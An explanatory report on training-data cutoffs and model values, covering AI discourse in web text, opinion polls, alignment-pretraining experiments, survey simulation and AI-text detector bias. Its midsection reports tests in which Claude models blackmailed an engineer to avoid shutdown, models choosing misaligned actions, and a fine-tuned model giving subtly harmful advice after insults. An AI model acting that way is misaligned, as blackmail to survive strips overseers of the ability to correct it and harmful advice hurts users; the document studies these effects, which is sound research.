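Tice and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much of the older web discussed AI. Their main training text came from Common Crawl scans made between 2013 and 2022, according to *DataComp-LM* (2024), so it is close to what a cutoff at ChatGPT's release would keep. To remove discussion of AI, they used a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of documents. It flagged any document that contained a term such as "OpenAI" or "Skynet", the villain of the *Terminator* films. It also flagged any document that contained both a word like "robot" and a negative word like "kills". The true share is probably well below 9.3%, because the researchers accepted many false matches in order to miss as little as possible.

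Most flagged documents mentioned an intelligent machine or other non-human entity in negative terms. To check the blocklist, the researchers labelled 529 documents by hand. Natural examples of AI behaving well were rare among them.

The older text also includes non-fiction. One flagged page reports a public meeting at Carnegie Mellon University on the US Defense Department's use of AI, where some people argued that AI could reduce civilian casualties. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation that tracks opinion on AI and morality, says that someone working on Google's language model LaMDA speculated in 2022 that it was self-aware, and that scientists and philosophers generally did not accept this. A cutoff would keep that argument and some early writing about AI companions, since the film *Her*, about a man who falls in love with an AI system, came out in 2013 and companion apps such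 as Replika already had users.

The main thing missing from older text is the experience of ordinary users. Even in late 2024, only 29% of Americans in the Sentience Institute's survey said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that chatbot use has grown since.

### Polls that span the cutoff

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

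| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The latest survey had 3,488 participants and a margin of error of 1.8 points, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The small changes since 2023 could be chance, but the 14-point jump between 2022 and 2023 is far too large for that. The jump coincided with the arrival of ChatGPT, though a poll cannot show the cause. A model trained on only the first two surveys would describe Americans who are mainly worried about AI as a minority, when they are now just over half. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* adds that excitement has fallen among young adults, who also have the least writing from before the cutoff.

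However, Pew's question is about feelings, and people can be worried for different reasons. Someone who fears losing a job and someone who fears that companies will mistreat conscious machines would give the same answer.

The Sentience Institute asks about morality more directly. In its surveys, support for banning the development of sentient AI (AI that can have feelings) rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024. These figures include people who only somewhat agreed and exclude those with no opinion. The last survey had 1,099 participants. With samples of about that size, a four-point change could be due to chance, but the eight-point rise is probably real.

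It is less clear whether people support the ban to protect sentient machines from suffering or to protect humans from those machines. The Sentience Institute reports that perceived risk and trust in governments, AI companies and AI systems predict support for restrictions, from slowing development to outright bans. It also found that concern for the welfare of AI systems rose between 2021 and 2023, so both motives may contribute to support for the ban.

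Many people have no settled view on whether AI can be sentient. In the 2024 survey, 17% said that sentient AI already existed, 45% said that it didn't and 38% were unsure. When asked whether sentient AI was possible, 40% were unsure. A model that confidently took either side would misrepresent a large part of the public.

Survey results also depend on where participants are recruited. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) gave the 2024 survey to another 1,510 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of the Prolific participants, 57% supported the ban, nine percentage points fewer than in the nationally representative sample, and they expressed less moral concern for AI. They were also more liberal, less religious and more used to AI. But the measured demographic differences, including experience with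 AI, explained only 4.3% of the gap in moral concern, so a developer could not correct for it by reweighting the answers. Since developers often hire raters through similar websites, ratings on questions about AI may be skewed in the same way.

Both series of polls cover only the United States. They give good evidence that American opinion has changed since the cutoff, but they can't show whether opinion elsewhere has moved in the same direction.

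### The dispute in late 2026

Prominent people and companies openly disagree about how to treat AI systems. In October, Anthropic announced a rule, effective 12 November, against prolonged, pointless cruelty towards its models. Business Standard's *Can AI ‘feel’ pain?* (2026) reports that the rule applies only in extreme cases and that the company is very unsure whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot (2026), he thinks a model that learns in training that its welfare matters will be very hard to control.

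On 30 October, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure the responsibility of the humans behind them (Catholic World News, 2026).

Philosophers had discussed versions of all three positions long before 2022, but older text cannot contain people's responses to them now that a company has rules about how its customers treat a chatbot. Suleyman's objection is also partly about training data, because it implies that developers should keep some views about AI away from the models.

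### How portrayals of AI affect a model

The following experiments test whether a model tends to behave like the AI systems in its training text. If it does, training on a lot of text about murderous robots could make it behave worse. This idea is related to Suleyman's prediction, but none of the experiments tests that prediction directly.

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns, on about 550 billion tokens each. The models differed only in their training text about AI. The researchers tested the effects of adding text about well-behaved AI and of adding text about badly behaved AI. Other language models wrote both kinds of text in forms such as news articles, research papers and film plots. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action when the prompt told them only that they were an AI.

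| Text about AI in the corpus | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Badly behaved AI added only at the end | 74% | 48% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 12% |

Picking answers at random would score 50%, so the 45% for ordinary web text may partly reflect a small model's poor grasp of the questions. Adding text about badly behaved AI throughout training made little difference before post-training, and none on questions that had no matching documents. After post-training, the model trained with this text did better than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. The same kind of text had a much larger effect when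 it came at the end.

Adding documents about well-behaved AI worked best. Even on questions without matching documents, it cut the rate of misaligned choices before post-training from 40% to 6%. But these documents may not be necessary. In the same study, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, open models of about the same size trained on far more data, chose the misaligned action 13% and 14% of the time under the same kind of prompt, without any of the added documents.

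### A corpus whose AI characters are mostly fictional

The ordinary web text in this experiment was close to what a date cutoff would keep, and removing its AI content made the model behave better. This suggests that the way older text portrays AI does some harm. Tice and colleagues did not compare text from before and after 2022, so the experiment does not show that newer text would do less harm. The rise in public concern suggests that newer writing about AI could be even more negative.

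Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think that science fiction is partly why Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in tests to avoid being shut down. They believe that the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI character to act. In a related test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. The researchers did not train a model on data without science fiction, so the evidence is indirect.

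To reduce how often a model resorted to blackmail, researchers trained it on fictional stories about admirable AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. With a large enough set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Tice and colleagues had much less success with fiction when they added public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. These novels reduced misaligned choices much less than documents about AI in high-stakes situations did. One likely reason is that most of each novel is about something other than AI. Anthropic's stories also described the AI's reasons and inner life, and Anthropic's models were probably more capable of learning from them. Fiction can therefore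 influence a model, but counting the fictional robots in a corpus is a poor way to estimate how much.

Stories about human characters can also affect how a chatbot behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with no AI in them. In 100 of the stories, a helpful person started giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which a user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations with insults.

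In further tests, the chatbot learned more from characters who resembled it, picking up the habits of helpful people more than those of dismissive ones. If this also holds in pretraining, a patient teacher in an old novel might influence a chatbot more than a murderous robot would. A chatbot trained on a corpus without AI characters would then still have many other characters to learn from.

The same study found that the chatbot adopted more habits and moral beliefs from characters at elite universities such as Yale than from otherwise identical characters at less prestigious ones. The researchers fine-tuned models on short artificial stories, so the effect may be weaker in a large corpus. But the finding raises the possibility that a model gives some groups' views less weight even when their writing is in the training data.

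### What later training leaves of the effect

In March 2026, OpenAI used some of Tice and colleagues' documents to train a larger model, similar to its o4-mini. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares three versions of the model. One was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither set. All three then had further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

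On multiple-choice questions like those in the original experiment, the versions still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On more realistic chat tests, the two versions with added documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the one without. The three versions did not differ significantly on tests in which the model had to carry out tasks. Training on documents about the problem may have helped more than training on documents about good behaviour in particular.

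Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a small amount of later training could reverse the effect. They had models choose ships for trading runs. The models first read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who followed a charter of fair rules, even when a cheaper choice was available. They then practised on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. In new cases where the fair choice was not the cheapest, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, to favour profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

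The model retained its knowledge of the charter, and its stated preference in conversation was to follow rules rather than make a profit. Text about AI may therefore have a lasting effect on a model's knowledge and stated views about a moral question, even if later training determines how the model acts.

Anthropic's results were more encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Their later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents, whereas OpenAI's later training had no safety content. This difference probably explains some of the disagreement, although the companies also used different documents and tests.

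Kutasov and colleagues also trained on a much smaller set of example conversations, in which the chatbot advised people facing ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of these cut misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%, averaged over three tests. A developer who uses a date cutoff can therefore improve a model's conduct with relatively little data. It is less clear where the developer would get the public's current views about AI if the corpus leaves them out.

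### Whether to leave views about AI out

A good argument for leaving recent views about AI out of value data altogether is that AI systems and their makers can probably influence these views more easily than any others. A company can train its chatbot to give a particular answer when asked whether it is conscious, and the company has a financial interest in what people believe. If users repeat the answer online, the next model may learn it as a human opinion. A human-only rule wouldn't prevent this, because real people would be repeating the answer.

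*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of trained denials of consciousness in 115 models, warns that training a model to misreport its own states may make it less honest about other things. This risk depends on the denials being untrue, and nobody knows whether they are.

Descriptions of the people who use AI can also change how models behave. *Social Priors* (2026) reports an experiment with four sets of documents that described AI users differently but kept the tasks and settings the same. The descriptions affected how much models trusted and cooperated with others, including kinds of people or systems that the documents never mentioned. Reports on how people use AI can become training data, so their writers may influence how future models treat people. A date cutoff would exclude all such reports written after 2022.

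The polls are evidence against part of this argument. AI companies generally want people to use and like their products, yet the public has become more worried as chatbots have spread, which is hard to explain if the companies largely control opinion about AI. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some companies also warn about the dangers of AI. People may also be easier to influence on whether AI can be sentient, since so many are unsure.

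A larger problem is that leaving out recent views doesn't make a model neutral. A model trained with a date cutoff still learns about AI from older fiction, technical writing and a few early polls. Removing discussion of AI doesn't give a model sensible views either. Tice and colleagues trained a model without most of that discussion, and its answers on personality tests were closer to chance than the ordinary model's, probably because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

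The developer then has to supply the missing views in later training, as Anthropic does with documents about its constitution. A rule meant to reduce AI companies' influence could give them more control over what models learn about AI. This objection seems stronger than the concern that some public opinions came from chatbots, because removing public opinions also removes those that disagree with the companies.

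A developer could instead leave out most recent web text about AI and add answers from representative surveys. These answers would come from known groups of people at known dates, and pollsters can ask each person how often they use AI. Comparing heavy users with people who never use it would help show whether chatbots had influenced the answers, although people who choose to use AI may have different views to begin with. Surveys of about a thousand people are small enough to repeat every year, and developers could use the results in post-training.

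## Tests on moral questions that arose after the training data ended

Yearly surveys can track how opinion on an old question changes. But some moral questions arose only after 2022, so text from before then contains no answers to them. A developer who keeps a date cutoff has to rely on the model to infer what people would think from what they wrote before the cutoff.

### New events, options and concepts

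How much older text can help with a moral question depends on what is new about it. Sometimes only the event is new. On 3 January 2026 the United States carried out airstrikes in Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, who then faced drug charges in a US court. Congress had not authorised the action. Nobody could have asked in 2022 whether this operation was right, but older text contains many arguments about national sovereignty, presidents who use force without Congress, and dictators who escape justice.

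Technology can also give people an option they did not have before. In 2023 researchers used stem cells, with no egg or sperm, to build models of a human embryo at about 14 days. Laws or guidelines in many countries bar scientists from growing human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days after fertilisation. These models never go through fertilisation, so it is unclear whether the limit should cover them. Specialists had anticipated the problem in guidelines from 2021, before anyone had made a model this advanced.

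The hardest case is a new concept, which people cannot easily fit into a category they already have. In March 2025, three Stanford University researchers proposed in MIT Technology Review that scientists might one day grow human bodies from stem cells to supply organs and test drugs. The bodies, which they called "bodyoids", would lack the parts of the brain needed for consciousness. Before people can say whether growing one would be wrong, they have to decide whether it is more like a patient, a corpse or a tissue sample.

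### Known questions and questions never asked

In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) tested how well old survey answers predict missing ones. They used the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2021, with 68,846 Americans and 3,699 questions, and reduced every answer to one of two options, such as agree or disagree. They then hid some answers and trained a model to predict them.

A language model called Alpaca-7B first turned the wording of each question into a list of numbers. Kim and Lee did not retrain Alpaca itself. They trained a smaller network on top of it, which shortened that list to 50 numbers and learned another 50 for each respondent and 50 for each survey year. People who answered in similar ways ended up with similar numbers. The three lists together form x₀, and each of three layers then calculates

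x_(l+1) = x₀ ⊙ (W_l x_l + b_l) + x_l,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and the network learns W and b from the data. The multiplication lets the effect of a question depend on who is answering it and when. Further layers turn the result into a probability that the person agrees, and a weighted average of these probabilities gives an estimate of public opinion.

| Hidden answers | AUC | Public opinion estimates within 5 points of the real figure |
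|---|---|---|
| Some people's answers to a question | 0.868 | 91.9% |
| Everyone's answers to a question in one year | 0.862 | 73.6% |
| Everyone's answers to a question in every year | 0.701 | 17.5% |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen "agree" answer than to a randomly chosen "disagree" answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model could still partly predict who would agree with a question it had never seen, but it was bad at estimating the share of people who would. If the real shares were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, random guesses would fall within five points about 10% of the time, not much worse than the model's 17.5%.

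For questions the survey had asked before, the length of the gap made little difference. Even when the hidden year was at least eight years after the last answers in the training data, the model ranked questions by public support almost perfectly. The survey stopped asking about busing Black and white pupils between school districts in 1996, and the model's estimate for 2019 was close to a Gallup poll result from that year.

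These results probably overstate how well a model would perform with a date cutoff. When Kim and Lee hid a question for one year, the model could still learn from the same people's answers to other questions that year, which a cutoff would also remove.

The figures for questions never asked are also probably a best case. Kim and Lee point out that the hidden questions were related to others in the survey, so the test doesn't cover completely new topics. Alpaca had also learned from web text in which people discussed many of the same subjects, whereas a question that arises after a cutoff is missing from both the survey and the text.

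Larger models may not solve this. GPT-4o is far larger than the model in Kim and Lee's system, but it correctly predicted 70.3% of individual answers to unseen questions, compared with 67.2% for their system. GPT-4o's prompt included the person's answers to the ten most closely related questions.

Predictions were less accurate for racial minorities, political independents and people with less education or income. A simpler statistical method that used no text had similar differences in accuracy, so gaps in the pretraining corpus may not be the cause. Kim and Lee think the more likely reason is that these people's opinions on different subjects are less closely linked, so one answer is less useful for predicting another.

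### Simulated respondents on recent events

A simpler method needs no training on survey answers. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a description of a person, with details such as age, race and party, and had it answer as that person. They called this silicon sampling. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee et al., 2024) was one of the early critiques. Simulated people from the same group often give answers that are too similar.

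In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) tried to build the best digital twins they could. They took 1,000 profiles of real people from US census data and estimated each person's political attitudes using data from about 15,000 survey respondents. GPT-5.4 then reasoned about each profile and gave a probability for every possible answer to 16 questions. The work comes from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result.

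The average error was 6.6 percentage points. The error was 1.8 points for voting intentions in the congressional elections and 2.1 points for approval of President Trump, about the same as the error from repeating a poll of 1,000 real people. The largest error, 12.8 points, was on a question about the strikes on Venezuela, which took place after GPT-5.4's training data ended. The question described the strikes, so the model had the basic facts.

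However, this question asked how much people had heard about the strikes, not whether the strikes were right. A question on whether the US military operation in Iran was a good use of taxpayers' money is closer to a moral judgement, and the error on that question was 4.6 points. Morris and colleagues do not say whether the operation came after the model's training data ended.

Some questions that pollsters could have asked decades ago also had large errors. The error was 10.1 points for willingness to vote for a new party's candidate and 8.8 points for making Washington, DC, a state. But a question that presented skilled immigration as part of the "Abundance Agenda", a recent political label, had an error of only 4.1 points, probably because people have long argued about skilled immigration. So whether a question is new seems to matter less than how well party loyalty predicts the answer.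 Party, ideology and past vote explain over 95% of the variation in presidential approval, but they poorly predict opinions that people are still forming.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, GPT-4o-mini generated answers for 1,500 people on whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes could be built. Its answers favored the less popular side and were almost never "don't know". The shortage of "don't know" answers is a particular concern for new moral questions, since many people will not have made up their minds.

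When Morris and colleagues increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), an independent study by Pew Research Center, also found that simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. Researchers at Prolific, which also has a commercial interest in human surveys, questioned 996 Americans and tried to reproduce their answers by simulation. They concluded that simulation suits early exploration but cannot replace measurement, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*.

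The studies disagree about how simulations distort differences between groups. Morris and colleagues found that their system made Republicans and Democrats too evenly divided on most questions. Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) instead reports exaggerated differences between demographic groups, with some answers appearing almost universal. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) also found that simulated publics are too polarised and that people within each party are too alike. The findings may differ because Morris and colleagues asked for probabilities rather than a single answer. A developer could not fix the results for a new question just by widening or narrowing the gaps between groups.

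In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee and Perelli (2026) built simulated people from past survey answers. They found that these personas matched real groups better on unseen questions when more past answers were available.

### Models trained only on historical text

Some researchers have trained models with much earlier cutoffs. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. Its answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. Ranke-4B, from the University of Zurich, is a family of smaller models with cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to daily.dev.

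SourceForge's *History LLMs* describes the Ranke models as "aggregate witnesses" to the textual culture of their time. Textual culture is much narrower than public opinion. Talkie's sources are books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, and most people alive before 1931 never wrote any of these. Women, poor people and people under colonial rule had far less chance to publish than educated men in rich countries. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* compares using talkie to talking with a well-read gentleman of the imperial era who is full of bad ideas.

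Nothing in talkie's sources discusses embryo models, so talkie would have to answer a question about them from the nearest older debate. That might be the debate on eugenics, the movement to control who had children. Many educated people supported eugenics at the time, while few of the people it targeted could publish a reply. The answer would therefore be out of date and reflect an unrepresentative group of writers.

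It is hard to check how well such a model represents its own period. The large archive of American polls that Kim and Lee used goes back only to 1935. Researchers could compare the 1939 and 1946 versions of Ranke-4B with early polls, but not the versions with earlier cutoffs.

Modern AI also influenced Talkie's chat version. Its developers fine-tuned it on questions and answers taken from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals and encyclopaedias. Talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* explains that they then trained it further, using a language model to judge its replies. Its replies therefore partly reflect what a modern AI system rates highly, even though all the pretraining text is at least 95 years old.

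The developers also measured how unexpected short descriptions of historical events were to a model trained on pre-1931 text. Unexpectedness rose for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This suggests that a gap of a few years does less harm than one of decades, which is mildly encouraging for a 2022 cutoff.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a less clear result, using bits per byte, a measure of how hard text is to predict. Text from after each model's cutoff was 41% harder to predict for talkie's base model and 42% harder for a version of Llama 3.1 with a 2023 cutoff, even though only a few years of later text existed for the Llama model. The increase is therefore unlikely to depend only on how much the world had changed, and differences between the test texts may explain part of it. Style or vocabulary can also make a text hard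 to predict, so neither measure shows how far moral views have moved.

Asking a modern model to imitate another period is a poor substitute for training on that period's text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914. Its writing was less coherent than GPT-4o's, but it reproduced the period's style much better than a modern model.

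### Whether general principles are enough

A defender of the date cutoff can reply that people have always used old principles to judge new situations. A model that has learned what people think about war, consent and killing could do the same, and a user could supply the new facts in the prompt.

Some evidence supports this reply. The error on the Iran question was fairly small when the prompt stated the key fact in one sentence. Models can also use a few examples to do things their training text never mentioned. *Introducing talkie* reports that models trained on pre-1931 text could write some correct computer programs after seeing examples in the prompt, though far fewer than models trained on web text. But programming has right answers, and a model that can learn a new skill from examples can't necessarily predict what people would think of a new moral question.

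The reply works best when everyone agrees on which principle applies, or when the competing principles lead to the same answer. Suppose people can see a new case in two ways. Let w be the share who see it the first way, and let a₁ and a₂ be the shares of each group who oppose the practice. Total opposition is then

w·a₁ + (1 − w)·a₂.

A model may be able to learn a₁ and a₂ from older text, because they depend on principles that people already held, but w depends on how people see the new case. The value of w can decide the result when a₁ and a₂ are far apart, but hardly matters when they are almost equal.

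In an invented example, 90% of people who regard an embryo model as an embryo oppose growing it past the equivalent of 14 days, compared with 20% of people who regard it as a cluster of cells. If 30% of the public regard it as an embryo, 41% of the public oppose the practice. If that share rises to 60%, opposition rises to 62%, so a majority now opposes the practice even though nobody's principles have changed.

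Older text might give some clues about how people would view embryo models. People who oppose abortion, for example, may be more likely to see an embryo model as an embryo. But some of them might welcome embryo models because scientists could then use fewer real embryos. A language model trained on no text from after 2022 has little evidence for choosing between these two guesses.

The same problem can affect a new event. Someone who believes in both national sovereignty and punishing dictators has to decide which matters more in Venezuela. If political parties take opposite sides, many of their supporters may follow them, which makes opinion easier to predict. But the model would need each party's position, which is also a new fact. With bodyoids, people can't apply the principle that nobody should use a person merely as a source of organs until they decide whether a body that could never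 be conscious counts as a person.

Supplying facts in the prompt also lets whoever chooses them influence the answers. The survey question about Venezuela, for example, mentioned that Congress had not authorised the strikes, which draws attention to one principle over others. When Morris and colleagues added a longer briefing on current news to their prompts, accuracy fell on most questions because the simulated people treated the briefing as an instruction and gave increasingly similar answers.

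These limits matter less when someone wants help thinking through a question. A chatbot can explain both ways of seeing an embryo model and leave the decision to the user, which requires only older principles and the new facts. New opinion data matters more if the developer wants the model to reflect what people now approve of, or if the model has to act without asking anyone. Even then, the public may be undecided, as many people are about whether AI can be sentient.

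When a developer does need to know what the public thinks, surveying people once would help a lot. In Kim and Lee's test, when the training data included answers to a question from just one year, estimates of public opinion in other years were off by an average of 5.1 points. Small surveys could therefore fill this gap, as they could for views about AI, but someone would first have to notice the new question.

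## Tests of AI-text detectors on second-language, dialect and autistic writers

A human-only rule lets in what people write about new moral questions, but someone has to decide which text is human. Checking who wrote every web page is impractical, so that decision would often depend on an AI-text detector. If the detector wrongly rejects one group's writing more often than other people's, that group's share of the value data falls.

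### How detectors work

A perplexity-based detector measures how well a language model can predict a text. For a text of n words,

perplexity = e^(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to word i after reading the words before it. If each word had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Language models mostly choose probable words, so their text tends to have low perplexity, and the detector flags any text below a threshold. Some detectors also measure burstiness, or how much sentences vary in length and structure, because AI text usually varies less.

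Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, list a smaller vocabulary, simpler sentences and more repetition as common features of non-native writing. These features make text more predictable. A student might write "very important" three times because she doesn't know the word "crucial". A perplexity score measures how predictable the text is, but it can't show whether a common word came from a model or from a writer who knew few others. Mistakes such as an odd word or a missing article make text less predictable.

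A trained classifier works like the quality classifiers that developers use on web pages, but it learns from examples of human and AI text. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, explains that some classifiers use features that people can inspect, such as perplexity, while others are language models fine-tuned on the raw text. The fine-tuned ones are usually slightly more accurate on familiar kinds of writing but can do much worse on a new genre. If the human examples include few second-language writers, the classifier has little chance to learn that their plain prose is human.

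Both methods need a long enough text because each word provides only a slight clue. If the clues were independent, the difference between human and AI text would grow in proportion to the number of words, n, and the random variation only in proportion to √n, so the difference would be three times as clear in a 900-word text as in a 100-word one.

### The 2023 study of TOEFL essays

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues made the charge of bias widely known in 2023 with *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven popular detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of these essays on average, but were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders.

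To test whether vocabulary was the cause, the researchers had ChatGPT change the essays' word choices. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, reports that the detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made them sound more like a native speaker's, and far more of the eighth-graders' essays after it simplified their vocabulary. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors had flagged also had lower perplexity than the rest.

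The test supports the vocabulary explanation, although the edited essays were no longer purely human, so some of the extra flags on the simplified essays could be correct. But ChatGPT had also edited the TOEFL essays, and detectors flagged those less often after the edits.

The original comparison is weaker because its sample of 91 essays is small, the two groups differed in age and task as well as first language, and the results are more than three years old. Still, the results show that a human-only rule enforced with those detectors would have rejected plain human essays while admitting ornate machine text. When ChatGPT rewrote its own college admission essays in more literary language, detection fell from as much as 100% to 13% or less.

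### Thirteen detectors on the same documents

Park and colleagues compared each document with an edited version of itself, rather than comparing documents by different people. The editing company Wordvice, where one of the researchers works, supplied 135,389 documents by non-native writers, mostly academic papers and application essays. Native speakers had edited the documents, and company rules barred AI rewriting. To measure false positives, the researchers used the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022, which people almost certainly wrote themselves. The table shows results for seven of the 13 detectors tested.

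| Detector | Type | Originals wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Perplexity | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Language-model probabilities | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Language-model probabilities | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | Language-model probabilities | 0.6% | 0.3% |
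| Binoculars | Compares two language models | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Across all 13 detectors, the false positive rate on the originals ranged from 0% to 100%, but the study had no native writers for comparison. The highest rates are also weak evidence about non-native writers, because the researchers converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without adjusting the threshold for each detector. For log-likelihood, their conversion flags any document with a perplexity below e⁵, or about 148. The average score implies that a typical document had a perplexity of around 20, so the detector would probably have flagged almost any competent prose.

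The lowest false positive rates are also hard to interpret, because the study included no AI text. A tool that never flagged anything would have a rate of 0%. The paper also gives two sets of figures for the same years. MAGE's false positive rate on the originals is 16.7% in one set and 21.9% in the other.

The editing results are more useful because the author and content stayed the same. Editing made Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ flag more documents and made MAGE flag fewer. These shifts tended to be larger in more heavily edited documents, although the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in any detector's scores. Editing may raise perplexity-based scores because removing mistakes makes text more predictable.

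Professional editing makes one detector less likely to flag a writer and another more likely to. This complicates the 2023 explanation that plain second-language prose looks machine-made to detectors. If that were true of every detector, editing should have lowered every score.

### Dialect, disability and age

In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) tested four openly available detectors on a wider range of groups. All three work for Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, which offers its own detector. They collected 208,166 human texts and had language models write an AI version of each.

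The paper reports recall without defining it. For human-written texts, it seems to mean the share that a detector correctly labels as human, rather than the usual share of AI texts that it identifies. The paper's figures support this reading for three of the detectors on most groups. For example, the detector Desklib has a recall of 0.20 on human-written African American English and 0.66 on the AI versions, so it would label 20% of the human texts and 34% of the AI texts as human. With equal numbers of each, 37% of the texts it labels as human would be human-written, and the paper gives 38%. On this reading, the false positive rate is one minus the recall on human texts. The table gives Desklib's results.

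| Texts | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI versions caught |
|---|---|---|
| School essays by English learners | 23% | 99% |
| School essays by other students | 15% | 99% |
| School essays by disabled students | 19% | 99% |
| School essays by students without a disability | 16% | 99% |
| Short messages in African American English | 80% | 66% |
| Short messages in Singlish (Singaporean English) | 74% | 67% |
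| Short messages in standard American English | 65% | 88% |

English learners' essays were somewhat more likely to be rejected than other students', and the gap between students with and without disabilities was small. Rejection rates for Black and white students were similar, at 13% and 14%. These rates are weak evidence about dialect, since students who speak one at home may write school essays in standard English.

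Desklib did badly on all the short messages, including those in standard English. It flagged human messages more often than AI ones in both dialects, which is worse than random guessing. The extra 15 points for African American English could reflect bias, but the messages came from different collections, and some may be mislabelled.

Another detector, E5, wrongly flagged as AI 29% of the human messages in African American English but only 3% of those in standard English, and it caught almost none of the AI versions in either. A third, ZipPy, flagged at most 2% of human messages in any of the three varieties, but it looks fair only because it labelled nearly everything human, including practically all the AI text.

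E5's results for disability are unusable. The figures for human texts imply that it wrongly flagged 81% of essays by disabled students and 63% of those by other students, but the figures for AI texts imply the reverse.

Basu and colleagues also report very poor results on Gen Z English, with Desklib wrongly flagging 88% of it. But this collection consists of single slang sentences paired with formal equivalents, so it is a poor sample of what young people write. In their tests on real blog posts, Desklib wrongly flagged 8% of teenagers' posts and 20% of posts by people in their forties, and E5 showed the same pattern. The blog posts were written long ago, so this result doesn't establish how detectors treat young writers today, but it is evidence against the idea that informal youthful prose generally looks machine-made.

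### Autistic writers

Some autistic students and academics say that people have falsely accused them of using AI because their writing seems formal or formulaic. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran 59,947 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2. They compared posts from forums for autistic people with posts from forums on similar personal subjects.

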